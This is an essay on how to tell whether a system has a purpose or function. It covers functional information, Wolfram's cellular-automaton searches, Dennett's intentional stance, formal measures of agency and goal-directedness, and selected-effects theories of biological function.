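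In 2023, Hazen, the astrobiologist Michael Wong and seven colleagues proposed a general law that a system's functional information will increase if the system takes many different forms and some process selects among them for how well they perform at least one function. They intend the law to cover nonliving things as well. Stars have produced a growing variety of atomic nuclei, and the Earth a growing variety of minerals, and in both cases the stable configurations are the ones that last. Wong gave the example of mixed drinks in a Carnegie Science interview about his and Hazen's book *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). Bars serve only a small subset of the drinks that people could mix, because people have tried many combinations and dropped those that didn't taste good.

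Part of the law is nearly true by definition. As the required level of performance rises, the fraction of configurations that reach it can't grow. So if selection improves performance while the possibilities and the environment stay fixed, functional information can't go down. The law has substance only if nature keeps supplying new configurations and selecting among them, and the environment doesn't undo the gains. Sometimes it does. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes how the functional information of an HIV enzyme dropped when patients received antiviral drugs and rose again as the virus became resistant.

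Critics have asked how anyone could test the law. Sara Walker, who helped develop assembly theory, a rival account of complexity, told Quanta Magazine that she saw no objective way to do so. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most physical objects, including a single living cell, even in principle. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions nobody can calculate, though engineers know enough to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison seems generous, because navigators find out fairly soon whether their approximation was good enough, and people testing the law seem to have no similar check.

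Wong and colleagues suggest one test, on Saturn's moon Titan. Acetylene, which forms from methane in Titan's atmosphere, might form graphene on the surface. Graphene is a sheet of carbon atoms that takes up hydrogen well, and the stored hydrogen could help replenish the methane. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for the graphene. Finding it would support this account of Titan's chemistry, but failing to find it might not count against the law, because the surface might be under selection for something else.

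In *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, Root-Bernstein (2024) entirely rejects the view of Wong, Bartlett and colleagues. They answer in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that complexity can increase while simple entities remain widespread, and that their view does not put humans at the center.

Other researchers have since taken up the idea, particularly in medicine. *A new perspective on tumor progression* applies selection for function to tumors, where what persists may be very bad for the patient. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* adopts the term but warns that "function" may mislead. The meaning of functional information has also begun to change. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* explains it as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and execute functions, whereas Szostak's number measures how rare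 an ability is.

The word "function" also needs care in the search for purpose. Hazen told Quanta Magazine that "function" in a rock implies only that some selective process favors one entity over many other potential combinations. This idea may help in studying how minerals change, but if a crystal has a function because it is stable, then having a function in this sense doesn't distinguish a heart from a rock.

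### Wasteful artifacts and economical accidents

Economy can fail as a test of purpose in both directions. It misses many things that people made on purpose because, as Wolfram admits, traditional engineering doesn't come close to producing minimal systems. Of all the doubling rules, the six-color one looks most like an engineer's work, and it is also the slowest in the table. Real artifacts often have parts that look extraneous. A spare wheel does nothing on most journeys, and most of a pocketknife's blades are irrelevant to any one use of it. An observer who had guessed only one of the knife's purposes would count the parts that serve its other purposes as waste.

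Wolfram thinks it reasonable to suppose that more advanced technology will be minimal more often. If so, the test might work better on the products of an advanced civilization than on our own. But his supposition is a guess about makers nobody has met, who might value easy repairs over a short rule.

A fairer trial would use systems whose goal is known but which nobody designed by hand. Wolfram's *What's Special about Life?* describes many such systems. He started with a four-color rule that does nothing, changed one entry at a time at random, and kept each change unless it took the result further from a goal he had set. One goal was to make the column under the starting cell red for the first half of the run and blue for the second. The resulting rules did this in various ways. Their behavior was orderly near the column but often very complex on either side of it. When the goal was a pattern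 that lasts exactly 50 steps and then dies out, most of the solutions seemed to work for no obvious reason.

The extraneous behavior shrank when Wolfram made the goals stricter. In one series, he looked for rules that made all four colors equally common after 50 steps. Some rules happened to reach equality at that step and lost it afterward, and changing a single cell usually spoiled the result. When he also required the rules to withstand small disturbances, the ones that still met the goal exactly tended to make simple patterns. So a system's tidiness may be better evidence of how demanding its goal was than of whether it had one. Someone judging by extraneous behavior would have wrongly concluded that many of the rules he selected for an easy goal had no purpose.

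The opposite error is to infer purpose from economy alone. A soap bubble encloses its air in very nearly the smallest possible surface without anyone intending it. Wolfram points out that any procedure for finding minimal rules could likewise occur in nature without purpose or intelligence, and he considers this not all that unlikely for a search as straightforward as the one he ran.

Many systems show what Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*, which means that nobody can predict their behavior without running every step. He concludes that finding the minimal rule for a purpose can be arbitrarily difficult. Checking whether a given system is minimal can be just as difficult, so outside small collections like the three-color rules, an observer can usually say only that they haven't found a simpler system.

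Even a certain answer does not establish how the rule originated. If a blind search in nature produced rule 5407067979, its table, its speed and its 30.7 bits for doubling would be the same as if an engineer had chosen it. Whether it would also have the same function depends on its history, which no measure of economy takes into account.

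## Judging purpose from the simpler description

An observer can also ask whether mentioning a purpose makes a system's behavior easier to describe. In his note *Possible purposes*, Wolfram remarks that people generally speak of purpose only when it does. "It is trying to win" briefly describes a chess computer and rules out most of the legal moves in any position, while a description of the circuits that produce the same moves would fill many volumes.

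To apply this test, an observer needs two descriptions of the same behavior, one that mentions a purpose and one that doesn't, and a way to compare their length and accuracy. The test works better for goals than for other purposes, because knowing what a system steers toward helps predict what it will do next, while knowing what an umbrella is for does little to predict how it will move.

### Three stances

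The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea from *Intentional Systems* (1971) onward. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from the system's material makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction may fail, and only the physical stance will help.

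An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For example, the observer predicts that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would make it lose a rook later. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the stance greatly narrows the options even when it can't identify a single move.

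Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told him that a water pump could be protected by giving lightning a more obvious path to ground, because lightning always wants to find the best path but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett grants that the stance works only a little for lightning, and for the wrong reasons. But he holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if the stance predicts its behavior reliably and in great detail, and that having them consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

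The design stance comes closer to what people mean by the purpose of a tool, but Dennett was unclear about whether it involves a designer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) therefore divides it into two stances. In the first, the observer assumes only that the parts have functions, and in the second, also that a rational designer gave them those functions. Dennett argued that a designer's intentions can be irrelevant, as when someone buys an old-fashioned iron to use as a doorstop.

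### Gliders and a galaxy that plays chess

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that a shorter description can pick out something real, as well as being convenient for people who can't follow the details. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, where groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones to form bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Anyone who notices the bars can instead send a description of them and a list of the dots that don't fit. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one ever finds that description.

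The saving depends on the noise. If each dot independently has a 25% chance of being the wrong color, a good code for the exceptions needs on average about

900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730 bits,

so it is still worth mentioning the bars. If the chance is 50%, the exceptions take all 900 bits and mentioning the bars only adds to the length. One of Dennett's own pictures is this bad. The program that printed it also printed the clear ones, but nobody could learn that from the dots.

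Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton invented by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbors. At the next step, a cell will be on if exactly three neighbors are on, stay as it is if exactly two are on, and be off otherwise. This rule predicts every step without error, yet some patterns are much easier to follow as objects. A *glider*, which consists of five cells, recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. To find where it will be after 400 steps, one can apply the rule 400 times to all the cells in and around it, or count 100 cells along the diagonal. Counting gives the wrong answer if the glider hits another pattern on the way.

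The simpler description can save an enormous amount of computation. Gliders and other patterns can in principle form a universal computer, which could run a chess program. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometers across if each cell were a millimeter wide. Someone who knew only the rule could predict this pattern by updating trillions of cells over and over. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess, and knew which glider streams stood for which moves, could instead work out White's best move and predict the stream that would appear. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might break the computer.

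### Simpler in which language?

Whether a description is simple depends on what the person giving it already knows how to express. Wolfram points out that the digits of π have a simple description in traditional mathematics but normally don't outside it. An observer who didn't know that mathematics and saw a machine producing 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 would probably not think that producing those digits could be a meaningful purpose. He says the same of the center column of rule 30, which has a short description only for people who work with cellular automata.

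Computer scientists measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Write K_A(x) for this length in programming language A and K_B(x) for the length in language B. An interpreter can translate one language into the other, so

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on the data x. The choice of language therefore matters less as the record of a system's behavior grows. For a short record, c can be larger than the whole difference between the explanations, and an observer's choice of language could decide whether the system appears to have a purpose. No general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so observers usually have to compare the best descriptions they have.

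### Least action

A thrown ball is a useful test case, because the principle of least action makes its flight sound purposeful. For a ball of mass m moving straight up and down, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the flight:

S = ∫ (½mv² − mgh) dt,

where v is the ball's speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the ball leaves a hand at time 0 and returns to it at time T. To keep the work short, consider only paths of the form h = a·t(T − t), where a larger a means a higher flight. For these paths,

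S = (mT³/6)(a² − ga),

which is smallest when a = g/2. The resulting path, h = ½g·t(T − t), is exactly the one that Newton's laws give. Comparing all possible paths leads to the same answer.

"It minimizes the action" describes a falling stone much better than "it wants to reach the ground". *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that wanting to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. Minimizing the action does explain it, but this description is still no better than the mechanical one. The calculation above needed the time and place of the landing as inputs, whereas Newton's laws predict them from the throw. Some motions also don't minimize the action. When a weight bounces on a spring for more than half a cycle, the action of its path is stationary under small changes to the path, but other paths between the same endpoints have a smaller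 action. Since the action description is at best as good as the mechanical one, it gives us no reason to attribute a purpose.

### Every system fits some goal

Dennett considers an awkward case, the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would stay put, as this one does. Dennett replies that we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict.

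McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how general this problem is. They represent a system by its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of inputs and earlier actions. They attribute beliefs and a goal to the system together by imagining an environment that responds to the system's actions and in which a success may occur at any step. This environment need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if the policy is optimal in the imagined environment, meaning no other policy is more likely to achieve at least one success.

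Every policy is optimal for some such environment, because all policies do equally badly in an environment where success never occurs. Requiring a system's policy to be the only optimal one excludes these empty cases, but it only separates deterministic systems from random ones, regardless of purpose. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so are the policies in it, so a random policy is never the only optimal one. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where the first departure from it makes success permanently impossible. Rule 30, for example, is deterministic, so it is the only optimal policy for the goal of doing exactly what rule 30 does.

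The result can change if the system has limited abilities. For example, suppose a driver with no memory must leave a highway at the second of two identical exits. A driver who always turns leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns misses both. Turning with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so the best policy is random. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of this old problem. They admit that their framework can't distinguish natural attributions from silly ones, and they suspect that limits on a system's abilities may be part of the answer.

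Machine learning researchers face the same difficulty in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring the reward a system is pursuing from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that every behavior is optimal if the reward is the same whatever happens. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) considers systems that may be bad at getting what they want. A chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Each explanation pairs a reward with a planner, a procedure that turns rewards into behavior. If one planner is p and its reward is R, a second planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative will produce the same behavior from −R. The second pair takes hardly longer to write down than the first, so preferring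 the simplest pair doesn't reveal what the player wants.

### A dot and a marker

One remedy is to penalize each explanation according to the number of alternatives it was chosen from. Suppose a dot on a line moves one cell left or right at each step, and all ten of its steps are toward a distant marker on its right. The dot might be seeking any of twenty things on the line, but it could drift in only two directions. Both explanations allow for a wrong step one time in ten.

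| Explanation | Weight | Probability of the ten steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moves by chance | 1 | 0.5¹⁰ | 1/1024 ≈ 0.001 |
| It seeks the marker | 1/20 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.0174 |
| It drifts right | 1/2 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 | 0.174 |

If the three explanations start out equally likely, drifting right ends up with a probability of about 90%, seeking the marker with 9%, and chance with less than 1%. Drifting right and seeking the marker fit the steps equally well, but there are fewer possible directions than possible markers.

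Now someone moves the marker to the dot's left. A step to the left has probability 0.9 if the dot seeks the marker and 0.1 if it drifts right, so each left step multiplies the odds in favor of seeking by nine. Two left steps change the odds from ten to one against seeking to about eight to one in favor. If the dot keeps moving right instead, it soon becomes very unlikely that it is seeking the marker.

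The result depends on how we group the explanations. The score of 0.0174 is for one particular target. If ten of the twenty targets were more than ten steps to the right, the total score for "it seeks something" would include all ten and tie with the score for drifting right.

Moving the marker can't rule out that the dot could simply have a sensor that detects which side the marker is on and makes it step that way. With two sides and two directions, only four such rules are possible, so this one gets a weight of 1/4 and outweighs the explanation that the dot has a goal, however long the dot follows the marker. Orseau and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a thermostat, where the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

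*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a reason to treat animals differently from thermostats. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and a single mechanism is unlikely to cover exactly those cases. "It wants food" therefore groups together facts that a mechanical description would treat separately. In a thermostat, a single mechanism already covers all the cases.

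### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues apply this sort of comparison to whole families of explanations. A *device* maps its inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually chooses the actions that best serve it, with some rate of mistakes. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, the two families give the observed behavior the probabilities

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x), summed over devices d,

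M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x), summed over goals u,

where π_u is the behavior of an agent that pursues u imperfectly, and the weights w in each family add up to 1. If agents and devices start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Ideally, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, which were the possible goals. A device was a table that gave a move for each combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead. The table has 24 entries, each with four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, almost 300 trillion. The scores below are −ln M_d and −ln M_g, and the lower score indicates the better description.

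| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight run means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The slow run also favors an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route to it was unlikely without the goal. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to a different one. The agent explanation was favored there only when Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals, with a penalty that discouraged frequent changes.

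One weakness of the method is that it allowed only devices and agents, so it gave the random run a 92% probability of being a device. An explanation by pure chance, with all four moves equally likely, would have scored 100 ln 4 ≈ 138.6, better than either.

A system can count as an agent by this measure even if its mechanism is purely reactive. One of the networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes one line. The comparison somewhat favors agents, because it doesn't count the computation the observer needs to work out the best route to each goal. Orseau and colleagues warn that if devices are also penalized for running time, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty on goals to compensate. If running time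 isn't counted, a device's program can contain a planner, so the advantage of an agent description can't exceed the length of that planner's description.

### Consistent beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that doesn't depend on prediction. (POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are problems in which a decision-maker can't see the full state of the world.) They assume the observer knows how the system works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. An interpretation assigns a belief ψ(m) to each internal state m. If an input i takes the system from state m to state m′, then ψ(m′) must be the result of updating ψ(m) on i by Bayes' rule. To count as an agent, the system must also take the actions that are best for its assigned goal, given those beliefs.

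A counter goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. The coin is either A, which lands heads three times in four, or B, which lands heads one time in four, and both are equally likely at the start. Each head triples the odds that the coin is A, and each tail divides them by three, so we can consistently interpret the number k on the counter as odds of 3ᵏ to 1. If we add a light that comes on whenever k is above zero, the machine makes the best bet on which coin it is. A counter that can't go above 5 can't be consistently interpreted this way, because another head at 5 should triple the odds but leaves the number unchanged.

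This is stricter than asking for some goal that fits the behavior, and many useful machines that only approximate Bayes' rule would fail it. It still doesn't identify a purpose, because a shopkeeper could use the same counter and light to check whether more people have come in than gone out. Biehl and Virgo accept that a system's beliefs may be consistent without being correct, and they deliberately leave out how the system came to exist.

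### Measuring the strength of a goal

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a score that is a matter of degree. They take a utility function U, which says how good each outcome is, and consider policies that pursue U more or less reliably but are otherwise as random as possible. A number β sets how reliable the policy π_β is. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a system with policy π is then

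MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log (1/|A|) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, |A| is the number of actions available, and E_π is the average over what the system does. The score measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues U than by guessing at random.

For the dot, suppose the marker jumps to a random side before every step, and that each step toward it counts as a gain. A dot that steps toward the marker nine times in ten scores

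1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits per step.

A dot that never misses scores 1 bit, and a dot that always drifts right scores 0, because it moves toward the marker only half the time. Dennett's lectern also scores 0, since it can do only one thing. But the dot with the sensor gets the full score, because this measure compares goals with random choice, not agents with devices. Someone also has to choose U, and if they may choose anything, including "does exactly what it does", every deterministic system gets the highest possible score. Researchers have since tried to measure how strongly language models pursue goals.

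### Is the purpose real?

Anyone may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is a fact about the system. Dennett tests the instrumentalist view that goals are useful fictions for observers who can't do the physics by imagining Martians who predict everything people do from the movements of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they predict every vibration of his vocal cords. Dennett thinks they have still missed something objective if they don't notice that countless other sounds and finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

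Dennett places this "mild realism" between stronger views. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs altogether, and Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the minds of the people who saw it. Dennett answers Rorty by contrasting everyday psychology with astrology. Although some people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, nobody has done so by betting on them.

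On Dennett's view, two observers could interpret the same person differently, make different predictions, and do equally well over the long run. Each would dismiss as noise some of the behavior that the other explained. Dennett thinks there might be no further fact about which observer was right, though many realists would disagree. If there isn't, a thing could have two conflicting purposes with equal support, and choosing between them would be a matter of convenience.

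A good description of past behavior may also fail in new conditions. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah asks why a system that the intentional stance has predicted well so far should remain predictable in new situations. He thinks the answer has to come from outside the stance, such as from the system's mechanism. jbkjr agrees that the stance alone is not enough, but suggests requiring the attributed goals to predict behavior in unfamiliar situations too. Moving the marker is a small test of this kind.

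The criterion has trouble separating a function from a by-product, because "it pumps blood" and "it makes a throbbing sound" are both short descriptions that predict what a heart will do. Malfunction is also a problem, because physics can describe a broken clock as accurately as a working one. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whose criticism Vermaas and colleagues discuss, argued that whether an artifact is malfunctioning depends on the intentions of its designers or users. That answer doesn't work for hearts, so something other than the length of a description must make pumping their function and the sound a by-product.

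## Function as what a thing was selected for

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping helps to explain why animals have hearts. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright turned this difference into a general theory. He proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

(a) X is there because it does Z.

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts meet both conditions for pumping but fail the first one for making sound, because animals would still have hearts if hearts were silent. To apply the formula, an observer has to know how a thing came to be there or why it has stayed, which its present behavior may not reveal. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) describes much of the later debate as refinement of Wright's idea, though he admits that some of the philosophers involved resist that description.

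In *Nature's Purposes*, Allen, Bekoff and Lauder answer the objection that the formula puts an effect before its cause by distinguishing a single instance of a trait from its type. A particular heart has to exist before it can pump, so its own pumping can't have brought it into existence. But a newborn foal has a heart partly because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept the foal's ancestors alive.

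A more serious problem is that the formula fits too many things. In 1976, Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices chlorine gas leaking from a rubber hose. The gas knocks him out before he can mend the leak. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's formula, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which hardly anyone would accept. *Functional explanation* says condition (a) is clearly too weak.

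### Adding selection

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories that replace Wright's general "because" with a history of selection. On the *selected-effects* theory, as the philosopher Buller formulates it, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection at some point favored the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect. The leak has no function on this theory, because selection never favored it over alternatives for releasing gas.

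Zebra stripes are a good example because it isn't obvious what they are for. According to a leading hypothesis, which Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses as his illustration, they deter biting flies. Suppose that one zebra in a hundred was once striped, that stripes were inherited, and that striped zebras left 5% more offspring because fewer flies bit them. The odds of being striped then grow by a factor of 1.05 in each generation, so after 200 generations they are

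(1/99) × 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 175 to 1.

If stripes had not affected the number of offspring, the odds would have stayed at 1 to 99, apart from chance changes. The effect on flies therefore helps explain why zebras are striped today. Tourists also enjoy the stripes, but that had nothing to do with why stripes spread.

Garson doubts that selection explains why any particular zebra has stripes, because that depends on the genes it inherited and how it developed. Selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, or at least why some zebras have them. In the ruff, a wading bird, only about 1% of males look like females, but their unusual features can still have functions because selection may keep a trait rare.

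An obvious objection is that Harvey knew the function of the heart long before Darwin. Millikan replies that her critics expect a theory of function to analyze what people mean by the word, which she wasn't trying to do. Garson compares the theory to the statement that water is H₂O, since people could identify water long before they knew any chemistry.

### Hearts that cannot pump

The selected-effects theory also allows for malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did, while its ability to pump depends on its present condition. A heart with a large hole between its chambers may pump too poorly to keep its owner alive, but it still has the function of pumping because the defect doesn't change that history.

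Paul Davies objected in 2001 that selection can explain malfunction only if the damaged organ is still a heart. If hearts are by definition things that pump, an organ that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett answers him by saying that what kind of trait something is depends partly on its structure. A damaged heart still has roughly the structure of a heart, and it developed the way hearts do. Davies also denies that biologists need the idea of malfunction when they attribute functions, but it would be hard to do without it in medicine.

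### Functions that change or disappear

Traits often outlast the effects that first made them common. Feathers, for example, may have spread because they attracted mates, then helped keep animals warm, and later were used for flight. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, feathers would keep every function they had ever had. Useless remnants would also keep their old functions, so the tiny wings of kiwis would still be for flying and would all be malfunctioning.

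Peter Godfrey-Smith's *modern-history* version avoids this by counting as functions only the effects that explain why selection has maintained a trait in the recent past. Kiwi wings, for example, have lost the function of flight. Critics ask how recent the selection must be. Paul Griffiths, who developed a similar view, answers that the period must be long enough for mutations to have produced smaller or simpler versions of the trait, which would have spread if the trait were no longer useful.

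Griffiths's answer depends on suitable mutations having occurred. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002) points out that a trait may have persisted without any selection because no alternatives arose. It therefore requires that the trait was selected for its effect at some point, perhaps long ago, and that the effect recently contributed to survival and reproduction. On this account, a heart doesn't lose its function just because all recent competitors also had good hearts.

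### Things kept by trial and error

Selection can happen within a single animal's lifetime. A hungry rat tries various movements, finds that pulling a lever brings food, and pulls the lever more often. On most versions of the theory, the lever-pulling has a function, though the reasons differ from version to version.

| Version | What gives a thing its function | The rat's lever-pulling |
|---|---|---|
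| Wright's formula | It is there because of the effect | It is for getting food |
| Millikan's theory | The effect led to copying, or a mechanism with its own function produced the thing | It is for getting food, directly if later pulls are copies of earlier ones, and otherwise through the rat's ability to learn |
| Modern-history version | The effect explains recent selection | It is for getting food, but would lose that function some time after the food stopped |
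| Garson's generalized version | The effect led to copying or to lasting longer than rivals | It is for getting food, whether or not later pulls are copies |

Garson's version matters most for things that persist without being copied, such as the connections between nerve cells. In experiments in the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Many cells in the visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but over the next few months most cells there came to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because cells in kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept responding to both. The active connections must have displaced the inactive ones. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying visual information, because that is why they survived.

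On Garson's view, one thing can have conflicting functions. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while a drug user's learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against the theory. Garson accepts them and points out that the traditional theory allows them too, because selection among groups can favor the opposite of what selection among individuals favors.

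Rocks are a harder case for the generalized version. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but withstanding the waves isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson first answered that selection requires a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks scattered on a beach don't form one. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do affect one another's chances, because they grind against each other.

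Garson then measured how closely connected the pile was. In a two-dimensional pyramid of ten rocks, with rows of four, three, two and one, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a ratio of 0.4. In an infant rat, by contrast, several nerve cells at first connect to each muscle fiber and only one remains after two weeks, so when one connection succeeds, all the others to that fiber fail. But other critics imagined rocks crashing into each other in a landslide or a rock tumbler, where nearly every rock may hit every other.

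In 2024, Garson changed the definition so that members of a population must affect one another through their use of shared resources, as animals do at a water hole. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but don't use anything up, so the new definition excludes them, as intended. The change would be more convincing if the problem with rocks hadn't prompted it. The traditional theory also has trouble with such cases. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can undergo something like natural selection, including copying, but a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning.

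### Two copies of a doubling rule

The same theory applies to a cellular automaton. Suppose one disk contains a copy of rule 5407067979 because a computer search kept it for doubling the width of a row. A second disk contains the same rule because someone chose each of its 27 entries at random and happened to get the same table, at odds of one in 7.6 trillion. Both copies turn 12 into 1111 through the same steps, and no one could tell them apart by testing their behavior. But doubling is a selected effect of only the first copy, which is on its disk because it doubles.

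The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a fault changes the same entry on both disks so that neither rule doubles, we can reasonably call the first copy broken, because it has lost the ability the search kept it for. The second copy is now just a different random rule. If someone then mixes up the disks, nobody may ever find out which copy is broken, but on the historical theory one of them still is.

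Whether the search gave the first copy a function depends partly on how the search worked. Wolfram's search tested all the rules, and whether one passed did not affect the others. The philosopher Tim Lewens calls this kind of process *sorting*. In his example, waves and currents gather small pebbles at one end of a beach and leave large ones elsewhere. Garson denies that sorting alone creates functions, so by his definition the search may have produced only a list of rules that happen to double. The case would be different if the search had room for only one rule and replaced it whenever it found a faster one, because the rules would then compete for a place, which is arguably a shared resource.

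Wolfram's searches by random mutation are closer to natural selection, because each new rule was an altered copy of the previous one and competed with it. But he also kept changes that made no difference to the goal, so some entries in the final table have no selected effect.

Perhaps the programmer's intention gave the rule its function, and the search was only a way to carry it out. This is usually hard to tell, because the search keeps doubling rules because the programmer wants them. But if she makes a mistake, what the search selects for can differ from what she intended. Suppose she wants rules that triple a row, but a typing error makes the search keep those that double it. The search then selects for doubling, although she never wanted it.

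Doubling could also be a selected effect without anyone intending it, if a blind natural process kept and copied doubling rules because they doubled. And someone who finds the random copy and decides to use it for doubling has given it a purpose without any selection. Garson allows that minds may take part in selection, as when a breeder picks out animals, but he holds that the resulting function doesn't depend on what anyone now wants. He also offered the theory in 2016 as an account of biological functions, and didn't think failing to cover artifacts would count against it. So we can use the historical theory to identify what the search selected, but that doesn't establish that this is the rule's purpose in every sense of the word.

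### Swampman and the first useful trait

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and behaves just as Davidson would. Davidson was interested in whether Swampman's words would mean anything, but the case is also a problem for the selected-effects theory. The organ in Swampman's chest pumps blood as well as Davidson's heart did, but it has no function under the theory because it has no ancestors and so no history of selection. A torn valve would therefore not count as a malfunction, even though Swampman would need surgery to repair it.

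Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's heart has no function. They want to explain what functions are in the actual world, where hearts come from other animals with hearts, and they don't think intuitions about an accident that seems impossible should decide the matter. Similarly, a liquid that only looked and tasted like water wouldn't be water. On Garson's version of the theory, some of Swampman's brain connections could soon acquire functions as he learned, but his heart would still have none.

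This seems a fair reply about hearts, but the case is harder to dismiss for cellular automata. A computer that draws two-color rules at random will get rule 254, which makes a solid triangle, about once in 256 tries. Like Swampman, a rule drawn this way has no history of selection, but anyone can produce one. Someone who cares only about what the rule can do has little reason to care about its missing history. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) discuss an alternative for organisms that doesn't depend on history. It defines functions as regular contributions to biological goals such as survival, so Swampman's heart would have a function right away.

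The selected-effects theory faces the same difficulty when a useful trait first appears. Suppose a mutation gives one animal slightly better night vision, which helps it escape predators. On this theory, the improvement has no function yet, because selection hasn't favored it over anything. Defenders say that the first animal was just lucky, and that the theory should distinguish luck from function. If the animal's descendants then do better because of their night vision, the trait gains a function. There may be no exact generation in which this happens, but many useful distinctions have vague boundaries.

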